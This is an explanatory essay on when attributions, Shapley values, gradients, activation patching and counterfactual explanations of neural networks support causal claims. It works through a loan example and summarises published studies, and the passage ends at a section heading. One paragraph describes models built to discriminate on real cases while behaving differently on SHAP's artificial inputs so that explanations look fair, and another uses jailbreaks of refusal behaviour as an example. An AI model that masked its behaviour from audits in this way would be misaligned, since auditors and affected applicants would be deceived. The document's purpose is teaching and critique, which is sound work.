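# When explanations of deep network behaviour support causal claims

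## What a causal claim about a network says

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It takes in numbers describing a case (the fields of a loan application, the pixels of an image, the words of a prompt), passes them through a stack of layers, and returns an output such as a score, a label or the next word. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer before. The network's parameters are the constants in that arithmetic. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples, after which they stay fixed. The network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and they differ from one input to the next.

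Training produces a rule that nobody writes down and nobody can read off the network's millions or billions of parameters. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a trained model and one or more of its outputs and return a statement of what those outputs depended on. Some methods rank the input variables, usually called features, by importance, and others point to a part inside the network. Readers tend to interpret all of these statements as causal claims, but those claims can be about quite different things.

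A model-level claim is about how the output would change if the input changed. A component-level claim is about which internal parts of the network produce an output, and how. A world-level claim is about what causes the outcome that the model predicts, such as loan repayment. People easily mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. In the conference talk *Explainability of Neural Networks in STEM fields*, Grosse-Wentrup (2026) counted the distinction between interpreting a model and using it to interpret the process that generated its data among the field's key remaining challenges.

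### A loan example

The following case is invented, and small enough to check by hand. Amounts are in thousands. In the world of the example, two rules hold:

- A person repays a loan if their income is at least 35.
- A person's savings equal half of their income plus a personal remainder, which covers thrift, gifts and luck.

A bank has trained a model on past loans. The model's score is income + 2 × savings, and the bank approves anyone who scores 70 or more. The model uses savings because many past applicants misreported their income. Their savings tracked their true income, so savings helped predict repayment when the reported income was wrong.

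An applicant truthfully reports an income of 30 and savings of 15. Her score is 30 + 2 × 15 = 60, and the bank refuses her. An explanation method identifies her savings as a factor in the refusal. This is true of the model, because changing only the savings field to 20 would raise her score to 70, and the bank would approve her. But it would be false to conclude that more savings would make her repay in the real world, because repayment in this example depends only on income, and hers is below the threshold of 35.

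The mistake is easy to make because past applicants with larger savings did repay more often. Income raised both, so it is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even though neither affects the other. Training rewards a model for using any variable that helps predict the outcome, whether or not the variable affects that outcome. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of wet ground. It helps predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, but it does not cause tomorrow's rain.

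The same is true of other statistical models. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"* (2021), a reply to an essay by the statistician Leo Breiman, points out that people misread importance scores from complex models in the same way they have long misread the coefficients of simple regressions. How an analyst models the data does not affect whether the assumptions needed for a causal conclusion hold, so a more accurate network, or a better explanation of it, does not make those assumptions true.

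Knowing that a model uses only true causes of the outcome would not be enough either. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that one must still account for how the features affect each other. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) searched for the causes of a network's predictions while modelling the dependencies among its inputs. In their case study, ignoring those dependencies produced a longer list of causes, 14.9% of which were spurious according to the assumed causal model. Because this figure depends on that model and comes from one case study, it is more an illustration than a general error rate.

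### Why a network is an unusual causal system

A structural causal model is the standard tool for stating causal claims precisely. It is a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes and unobserved factors. The two rules of the loan world form such a model, with the variables income, savings and repayment. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, do(savings = 20) replaces the rule for savings with the constant 20. Income keeps its value because savings depend on income, not the other way round.

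Setting a variable differs from observing it. If the bank learns that an applicant has savings of 20, it has reason to think she earns more than an applicant with 15, and so is more likely to repay. If a relative gives 5 to our applicant, who has 15, her savings also rise to 20, but the bank has learned nothing about her income.

A trained network is a structural causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023), a study of what happens when researchers disable parts of a language model, explains how the parts correspond. The input is the external conditions, the activations and output are the variables that depend on it, and the arithmetic of the layers supplies the equations. A researcher intervenes by overwriting an activation with another value and running the rest of the computation.

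Neural networks are easier to experiment on than most causal systems. A researcher can run the same input through a network a thousand times, changing one number each time and recording the effect on every other number. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it under identical conditions. McGrath and colleagues describe the difficulties of causal analysis in networks as "almost the opposite" of the usual ones, since the analyst knows the causal model completely, down to each parameter. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure or set so precisely. They conclude that claims about a network's structure can be held to the highest standard of experimental test.

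Complete causal knowledge at this level explains very little. Geiger and colleagues observe that in one obvious sense we already have all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but that these facts give people no understanding of how it works. In an early attempt at causal explanation, *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) remark that a network's structure and weights are already a causal representation of it. One could truthfully say that a certain neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian, but that would not help anyone who wanted to know whether the pedestrian's head mattered. Harradon and colleagues therefore compressed the activations into a smaller set of more readable variables and studied the causal effects of those. Any component-level claim requires such a choice of variables,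 and McGrath and colleagues concede that the right unit of analysis remains unclear.

Being able to intervene freely on a network therefore makes model-level claims fairly easy to check. It also makes component-level claims checkable, once someone has settled which parts to talk about. It does not help in the same way with world-level claims. However often one sets the savings field to a new value and reruns the network, the results are only about its scores. McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal model of its own computation, but they do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

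### Whether the evidence can answer the question

Two terms from causal inference help explain why a claim fails. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the causal question if computed without error. For the model-level question about our applicant, the estimand might be the change in her score when the savings field goes from 15 to 20 and the income field stays at 30, which is 10. An estimand is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it.

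Suppose an auditor has no access to the bank's model, only a list of past applicants with their scores, and everyone on the list has savings equal to half their income. The rule income + 2 × savings then gives the same scores as the rule 2 × income, which ignores savings. Raising savings by 5 would add 10 to the score under the first rule and 0 under the second, and the auditor can't tell which rule the model uses. A longer list of the same kind would not help. If the bank let the auditor run the model once, with an applicant's savings changed and income held fixed, the result would show which effect is right.

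Suppose the auditor asks instead why borrowers repay. On the same list, "people repay if their income is at least 35" fits exactly as well as "people repay if their savings are at least 17.5". Access to the model doesn't help here, because experiments on the model don't change any borrower's income or savings. The auditor would need a trial that gave money to some borrowers and not to others, or records of people whose savings are not half their income, together with an assumption that these people differ from the others in no other way that matters.

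Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, use these ideas to sort the ways in which explanations go wrong. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.) An estimate may be noisy, or the type of explanation may be too simple to fit the network. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, which is a failure of identifiability. Or the measured quantity may not be the one the claim is about. The misreading of the loan explanation is of this last kind, because someone reported a figure about scores as a fact about repayment. The figure of 10 is exact, so larger samples would not correct the mistake.

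### A template for the claim

Judging a causal reading therefore starts with writing the claim out in full. Five parts are enough for most purposes: the variable, the intervention on it, the comparison (what the new value is measured against), the population (the case or cases the claim covers) and the outcome. The table gives these parts for the loan applicant at each level. For the component-level column, we assume that the network first computes an internal value h = 2 × savings and then adds it to income.

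| Slot | Model-level claim | Component-level claim | World-level claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | The savings field in the input | The internal value h | The money she has saved |
| Intervention | Set the field to 20, leave the income field at 30 | Set h to 40, leave the rest of the input as it is | Give her 5 more, leave her income at 30 |
| Comparison | The field at 15 | h at 30 | Savings of 15 |
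| Population | This applicant | This applicant | This applicant |
| Outcome | The model's decision | The model's decision | Whether she repays |
| Result | Refusal becomes approval | Refusal becomes approval | No change: she does not repay |

"Savings mattered" could serve as a loose summary of any of the three columns, and it is false of the third.

The comparison, outcome and population slots also matter. If her savings were 17, her score would be 64 and the bank would still refuse her, so whether savings "affected the refusal" depends on which alternative the speaker has in mind. Raising the savings field by 5 adds 10 to every applicant's score, but it changes the decision only for those who start at 60 or above and below 70. The claim "savings affect our decisions" therefore applies only to applicants in that range, even though "savings affect our scores" applies to all of them.

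The intervention is the part of a causal claim that people most often leave unspecified. Raising the figure in the income field doesn't change the savings field, but a real pay rise would change savings too. This difference matters when anyone uses the explanation to give advice.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Once the claim is written out, we can work out what kind of evidence it needs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The first rung, association, is about whether A varies with B. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether B would have been different for this particular input if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the rung above.

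*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to research on the internals of language models. Its running example is the question of what inside a model is responsible for refusing harmful requests. Developers train language models to decline these requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway.

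On the rung of association, a researcher records the activations at some layer for a set of prompts and notes whether the model refused or complied with each. If the activations predict refusal, the researcher can decode refusal from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer may encode something else that influences both the recorded activations and the refusal, which would confound the relationship between them.

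To reach the rung of intervention, the researcher replaces the activations at that layer with a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares how often the model refuses. A difference supports the claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues note that it does not support the conclusion that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. Other pathways might produce the same behaviour, and new jailbreaks might differ from the tested prompts.

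The counterfactual question is about a single event. For example, if a jailbreak worked on one prompt, the question is what change in the activations would have made the network refuse. A good answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model that explains why the network should behave similarly on them.

There is some dispute about how much the top rung requires. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual has three steps: infer the unobserved conditions of the actual case from what was observed, make the change, and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. For the loan applicant's real finances, the first step gives a remainder of 15 − 30/2 = 0, which is needed to calculate what her savings would be after a pay rise. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run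 with its value from another run, performs only the middle step. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have answered if its fifth layer had held the values it takes for "The Colosseum is in".

For a network, this objection seems too strong as it stands. If the computation involves no randomness, the only external condition is the prompt, which the researcher has, so nothing about the original run needs to be inferred. Rerunning the prompt with the fifth layer replaced shows what that run would have produced. McGrath and colleagues also define an effect this way, for one given input. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as an open problem. Their warning has more force in two common situations. First, a study may report only an average over many prompts,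 from which readers can't tell what would have happened on any one of them. Second, the claim may concern a concept, such as what the model would have answered had it placed the tower in Rome. Researchers then have to decide which activations carry that concept and what should stay fixed when it changes, and the patch does not determine either.

Joshi and colleagues describe three widely used methods whose results are usually taken to show more than the evidence supports. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that represents each of a network's activations as a combination of a few internal features. Automatic interpretation uses a language model to write a short description of what each internal feature responds to. Circuit discovery looks for a subset of components that together produce a behaviour.

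| Method | Interpretation that people want to draw | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The internal features correspond to a unique set of concepts | The internal features reconstruct the activations of the training data well while few are active at once (association) |
| Automatic interpretation | The internal feature stands for the concept in its description | The description predicts on which new texts the internal feature is active (association) |
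| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Disabling the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts (intervention) |

Joshi and colleagues put all three of the desired interpretations on the counterfactual rung, which does not quite fit claims of uniqueness. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that a claim to have found the only circuit fails for lack of identifiability, meaning that the experiment is of the right kind but has not ruled out the alternatives.

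To measure how common the mismatch is, they ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They assigned each claim one rung for its method and one for its wording. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method reached (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). In 12.4% of the claims, the wording was two rungs too high, typically because a paper had shown that something can be decoded from the activations but wrote that the model "encodes" it. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space is not the reason.

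A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation behind these figures. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, repeated the classification, they agreed only moderately on the rung of the wording (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The scheme also put words such as "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" on the top rung by rule, and it scored hedged claims as if they were unhedged. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the share fell to 47.0%. They state that the rate is not evidence against the findings themselves.

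The study measures vocabulary, which is useful to know when relying on such papers. If the only evidence is that a classifier could predict a concept from the activations, "the model encodes it" should be read as saying that the concept can be decoded from the activations. After a patching experiment, "the circuit for this behaviour" means a set of components whose replacement changed the behaviour on the prompts tested.

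## Reading feature attributions and saliency maps

A feature attribution scores how much each of a model's input variables contributed to one particular output. When the features are an image's pixels, software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. To judge whether either can be read as a list of causes, a reader needs to know what the calculation compares the actual input with and what it does with the other features when it changes one.

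### Shapley values

Many attribution methods use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. If the members join one at a time, each changes the proceeds by an amount that depends on who has already joined. A member's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining.

In a model, the features take the place of the members and the output takes the place of the proceeds. Write S for a set of features, and v(S) for the average output when those features have their actual values and the rest are missing. The credit for feature i is then

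φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where S contains the features that come before i in the order. The credits always add up to the gap between this output and the average output. In the loan example, suppose the average applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 20, and so scores 80. Our applicant scores 60, so the credits for her income and savings add up to −20.

A network can't run with a field missing, so any missing field has to be filled in. The three main proposals for doing this each have their own value function v(S). Below, E is an average, f is the model, X is a randomly drawn case and x is the case being explained.

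- The conditional version fills the gaps with values that tend to accompany the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The marginal version fills them with values from the whole population, whatever the known ones are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Most papers call this version "interventional".
- The causal version sets the features in S by intervention and lets the causal structure of the world determine the rest: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

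Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small model to show how much the choice between the first two matters. The model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and its output is x1. In the data, both inputs are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half, so they are always equal. At the point (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the inputs. The causal columns in the table below use the definition from *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020).

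| | Conditional | Marginal | Causal, if x2 causes x1 | Causal, if x1 causes x2 or both share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(x1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(x2) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for x1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Credit for x2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Only v(x2) differs. In the conditional version, knowing that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is 1 too, so v(x2) is 1. x2 raises the average output from 1/2 to 1 if it joins first and adds nothing if it joins second, so its credit is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4. In the marginal version, x1 keeps its usual mix of 0s and 1s whatever x2 is, so x2 never adds anything.

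The versions suit different questions. Conditional credit measures how much learning x2 helps someone guess the output. Marginal credit measures the effect of changing the x2 input while leaving x1 alone, so it is a claim about the model. Causal credit measures the effect of changing whatever x2 records in the world. That effect depends on whether x1 would change as a result, which we can't determine here from the model or the data.

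Causal credit describes how the model's output would respond to an intervention in the world. It could show how a bank's score would change if someone's real finances changed, but not whether that person would repay, so it still isn't a world-level claim about repayment.

### The dispute over the three versions

SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, started from the conditional definition. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, its developers approximated them with marginal ones, assuming that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the approximation. They distinguish a person's real properties from the numbers entered into the program. The numbers cause the output, and overwriting one leaves the others unchanged.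 Averaging over the untouched inputs in their usual proportions therefore gives the effect of the intervention, without requiring knowledge of how the real properties affect each other.

Their argument also shows that conditional credit is not evidence that a model uses a feature. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from a US health survey of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index a share of the credit, because it correlates with features the model used. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers removed.

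The main objection to marginal values is that they require impossible inputs. To calculate v(x2) in the example above, the marginal version runs the model on the input (0, 1), which never occurs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the case of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Changing the third feature alone almost always breaks this rule, and the model learned little about such inputs in training. The resulting credits can depend on behaviour that no real case triggers. For example, a model that outputs x2 instead of x1 gives the same answer on every real input, but its marginal credits for x1 and x2 are 0 and 1/2 instead of 1/2 and 0. Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack in which researchers built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently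 on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

Marginal values can still be true as model-level claims despite this objection, because the network does return a definite output for (0, 1), and anyone who falsified one field of a form would get it. But a marginal value is a poor guide to why a model behaves as it does on ordinary cases if most of the calculation concerns cases that could never arise.

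Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose, and they tested each version on a task that they thought suited it. For the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They then let each hypothetical applicant reset features to their average values, starting with those that the Shapley values ranked as most harmful. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than the conditional one. This result is largely built in. In a linear model, the marginal credit for a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what resetting the feature changes. (Our applicant's credits are 1 × (30 − 40) = −10 for income and 2 × (15 − 20) = −10 for savings.)

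For the second task, Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes. The model they used tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be the cause. Conditional values spread the credit over the whole group, which helps a biologist choose genes to test but doesn't identify the cause within the group. The simulation was also favourable because no unmeasured factor affected both the genes and the response. Being "true to the data" here means reflecting its correlations, which support a causal conclusion only with further assumptions.

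Heskes and colleagues object that marginal and conditional Shapley values both ignore how features affect each other. In their first example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Marginal values give identical explanations for two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter, though a person would want to mention that 13 degrees is warm for winter. Causal values give the season some credit because it affects the temperature. In a second example, a model predicts hotel occupancy from the season and ignores the temperature. Conditional values still credit the temperature, but causal values don't, because warmer air would not change the season.

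For our loan applicant, the causal credits are −15 for income and −5 for savings, compared with −10 each in the marginal version. Income's share is larger because a lower income also reduces savings. These figures rely on our knowing the rule that connects the two. With real applicants, someone would have to assume a causal structure, and running the model would not expose a mistake in it. Even with a correct structure, we have to choose which orders to count. A variant called asymmetric Shapley values counts only orders in which causes join before their effects, which gives income the full −20 and savings 0. Heskes and colleagues accept that the better choice may depend on the context.

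Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as general measures of feature importance, because each fix brings new complications. One of their arguments is that adding a redundant feature changes the credit of unrelated ones. For example, a model takes two independent coin flips, A and B, and outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, each gets a credit of 3/8. Adding C, an exact copy of B, to the list of features doesn't change the model's outputs, but it raises the conditional credit for A to 5/12. B and C get 1/6 each, which together is less than B had alone. If B were a sensitive characteristic and C a stand-in for it, two auditors could report different amounts of influence because only one had listed C.

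Their conclusion is right if "importance" means a single ranking that serves every purpose. A Shapley value with a stated value function is still well defined, but it averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added, and people rarely want to know that average. We can answer a question about one specific change, such as the earlier one about the savings field, just by rerunning the model with that change.

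### Gradients and baselines

Gradient methods start from a simpler quantity, the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. The simplest saliency maps show the size of the gradient at each pixel. This is a real effect of the pixel on the model's output, but only for tiny changes.

Suppose a model has one input, x, and its output is f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because the output stops rising once x reaches 1. A small change to x makes no difference, but setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

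Integrated gradients is a method designed to capture such larger changes. It picks a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and adds up the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With a baseline of 0, the slope in our example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). With a baseline of 1, the attribution is 0, because the output is flat between 1 and 2.

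Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, saw the same pattern in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They explained its output for ten images of the digit 0, and the network was very confident about half of them. Gradient maps for the images it classified correctly were close to blank, because its output had levelled off and small changes to a pixel barely affected it. Integrated gradients gave clear patterns for the same images. A blank gradient map therefore doesn't show that the network ignored the image.

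The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of an attribution. Relative to an empty form with zeros in both fields, our applicant's income contributes +30 to her score. Relative to the average applicant, it contributes −10. Both figures are correct, and they answer to different comparisons. For an image the usual baseline is entirely black, and then the path to the real image runs through a series of darkened pictures that the network may never have seen in training. (Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned, which researchers check by randomising its parameters, as a later section explains.)

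### A limit on what attributions reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a common inference, that increasing a feature with a positive attribution would increase the output, can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

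The reason is easy to see with a single feature. Here are three models, with the input at 2 and the baseline at 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (flat) |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 (rising) |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 (falling) |

Any complete method must give all three models an attribution of 1, so nobody can tell from the attribution whether a slightly larger input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has both.

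They state the result as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". The test's specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first description, in the worst case over all models that fit it. Its sensitivity is the probability of correctly accepting the second, again in the worst case. The theorem says that

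specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any candidate behaviour near the input with a function made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but the class of linear models doesn't, and attributions for linear models are reliable.

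Because this is a worst-case result, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images. For each dataset they trained ten networks, moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range, and compared the actual changes in output with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction raised the output and which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test changed single pixels, however, so it is weaker evidence about reading saliency maps by region, as people usually do.

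*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that attribute their outputs to groups of features, describes the theorem as the unsurprising result that a linear summary can't capture a highly non-linear model. This criticism seems mistaken, since the theorem requires only two linear pieces away from the input, and the table above makes the same point with functions about as simple. The paper also gives a more pessimistic result, that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing outputs to groups instead. Grouping may well help with correlated features, but it would not change the table, which has only one feature to group.

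The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. Gradients distinguish the three models above, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always detect sensitivity to a small enough change. For larger changes, they recommend setting the feature to each value of interest and running the model. This requires access to the model but no attribution method.

### When a partial dependence plot shows a real-world effect

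A partial dependence plot is one of the few feature summaries that can support a claim about the world, given the right assumptions. To draw it, an analyst sets one feature to the same value for every example in a dataset, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. The height of the curve at x is E[f(x, X_rest)], the same average that marginal Shapley values use when only that feature is known.

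This is a model-level quantity, but it has the same form as a standard formula for causal effects. Pearl's back-door formula gives the effect of setting a variable X on an outcome Y by averaging over other variables:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over X_rest of E[Y | X = x, X_rest].

If the model's output equals the average outcome for people with the given features, the two right-hand sides are identical. The statisticians Zhao and Hastie drew attention to this match in a 2019 paper, which Janzing and colleagues cite. The curve then shows the effect of X on Y in the world if four conditions hold:

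- The model accurately estimates the average outcome for each combination of features.
- The other features block every back-door path, meaning every route that links X to the outcome through a cause of X.
- None of the other features is itself an effect of X.
- The combinations of values that the calculation uses occur in the data, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate.

The loan example breaks the second condition because true income is a confounder, and recorded income doesn't fully account for it when some applicants misreport. Suppose the bank had a model that perfectly estimated the chance of repayment from recorded income and savings. Among people with the same recorded income, those with larger savings tend to have higher true incomes, so they repay more often. The plot for savings would therefore slope upwards, even though savings have no effect on repayment.

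The bicycle model shows what happens when the third condition fails. Its plot for the season is flat because the model uses only the temperature, but the season still affects how many people rent bicycles by changing the temperature. The plot does not show this indirect effect.

### What a zero means, and what to report

A score of zero is easily taken as evidence that a feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers used Shapley values to judge eligibility criteria, the rules for who may take part. The researchers took values close to zero to show that a criterion had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit.

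Raskutti and colleagues ask, for each method, what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant and whether a zero score establishes that. With many attribution methods, a feature that the model ignores always scores zero, but a zero score doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. Positive and negative effects may have cancelled out, or the method may not have measured the feature's effect where it occurs.

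| Result | What it means | A case where the feature still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Zero gradient | Tiny changes at this input have no effect | min(x, 1) at x = 2 |
| Zero integrated gradient | Effects along the path from the baseline add up to zero | x(2 − x) at x = 2, from a baseline of 0 |
| Zero marginal Shapley value | The feature's contributions average out to zero | The income of a loan applicant who earns exactly the average |
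| Flat partial dependence plot | Changing the feature has no effect on average | x1 × x2, if x2 averages zero |

The third row is probably the most common trap. An applicant's income of 40 gets zero credit, yet raising it by 5 would add 5 to her score. Conditional Shapley values lack even the one-way guarantee, since the duplicate feature received an attribution of 1/4 although the model ignored it. Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that cancellation is frequent in practice, and they know of no study that establishes how often it happens for causal Shapley values.

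In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list three misreadings that they say have appeared in published work: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. They say all three need strong assumptions about how the data arose. The third does, but the first two are claims about the model, which an analyst can check by running it. For instance, our applicant's savings have a marginal credit of −10, but adding one unit to the savings field raises her score by 2. Anyone advising her faces a separate problem, which is that a feature with a large credit may not be one she could usefully change.

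Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Four of the items fill most of the claim template from the previous section: the exact output being explained is the outcome, the definition of a feature (a pixel, a word or a whole field) gives the variable, the baseline gives the comparison, and the value function, or the rule for perturbing inputs, specifies the intervention. The other six cover the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties of the method, approximation error, checks that the attribution depends on the trained model, tests of its accuracy or stability, and known weaknesses. The checklist has no separate item for an assumed causal structure, so anyone who reports causal Shapley values, or reads a partial dependence plot as an effect in the world, should add one.

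## Explaining one decision by what would have changed it

One way to explain why a loan application failed is to describe an application that would have succeeded. This is more direct than dividing the score among the features, which the applicant may not care about. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* and called it a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000.

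### The nearest input with a different output

A counterfactual explanation is a claim that a model returned a certain output because some variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different output if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the original ones.

Finding them is like training in reverse, because the parameters stay fixed and the search adjusts the input:

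arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model, x the actual input, x′ the altered input, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the actual input. In practice, the program solves for x′, raises the weight λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

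The answer depends heavily on d. Our first loan applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 15, which give her a score of 60, and she needs 70. For the last row of the table, suppose that a typical applicant differs from the median by 20 in income and by 5 in savings.

| Distance measure | Nearest successful application | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | Income 30, savings 20 | Savings |
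| Sum of the squared changes | Income 32, savings 19 | Both |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the typical difference for that field | Income 40, savings 15 | Income |

Wachter and colleagues suggest the last measure as a sensible default because it accounts for how much each feature varies and tends to leave most features unchanged.

All three explanations are true claims about the model, and the bank can confirm each by entering the new values. There are infinitely many others, since any combination of values that scores 70 would also work. If the bank tells her only that her savings were too low, the distance measure determined which cause she was given.

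Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They looked for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, searching with the squared distance lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. Searching with the weighted distance kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34. For another student, the squared distance also led to a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4.

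For the two black students in the examples, the nearest counterfactuals under the weighted distance changed race as well as exam score. This is evidence that the predictions depended on race, because a change that made no difference to the output would only have added distance. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, but that doesn't show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a single counterfactual reveals only some of the features a decision depends on.

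Explaining a decision by what would have changed it requires no knowledge of how the world works. Wachter and colleagues compare a model's output to a belief. Someone who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn would trust him less if he were not, whether or not star signs affect honesty. They also defend changing one field while holding the others fixed, because an explanation can be used to check the record for errors. If a clerk mistyped an applicant's savings, correcting the mistake would leave her income field as it was. Using the explanation as advice is harder, because real changes to one feature often affect others.

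The same search is known to fail on images, because a change too small for people to notice can often make a network assign a picture to a different class. Such an adversarial perturbation is formally a counterfactual, but it doesn't help a person understand the decision. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered input must be realistic as well as close to the original.

### When either of two conditions is enough

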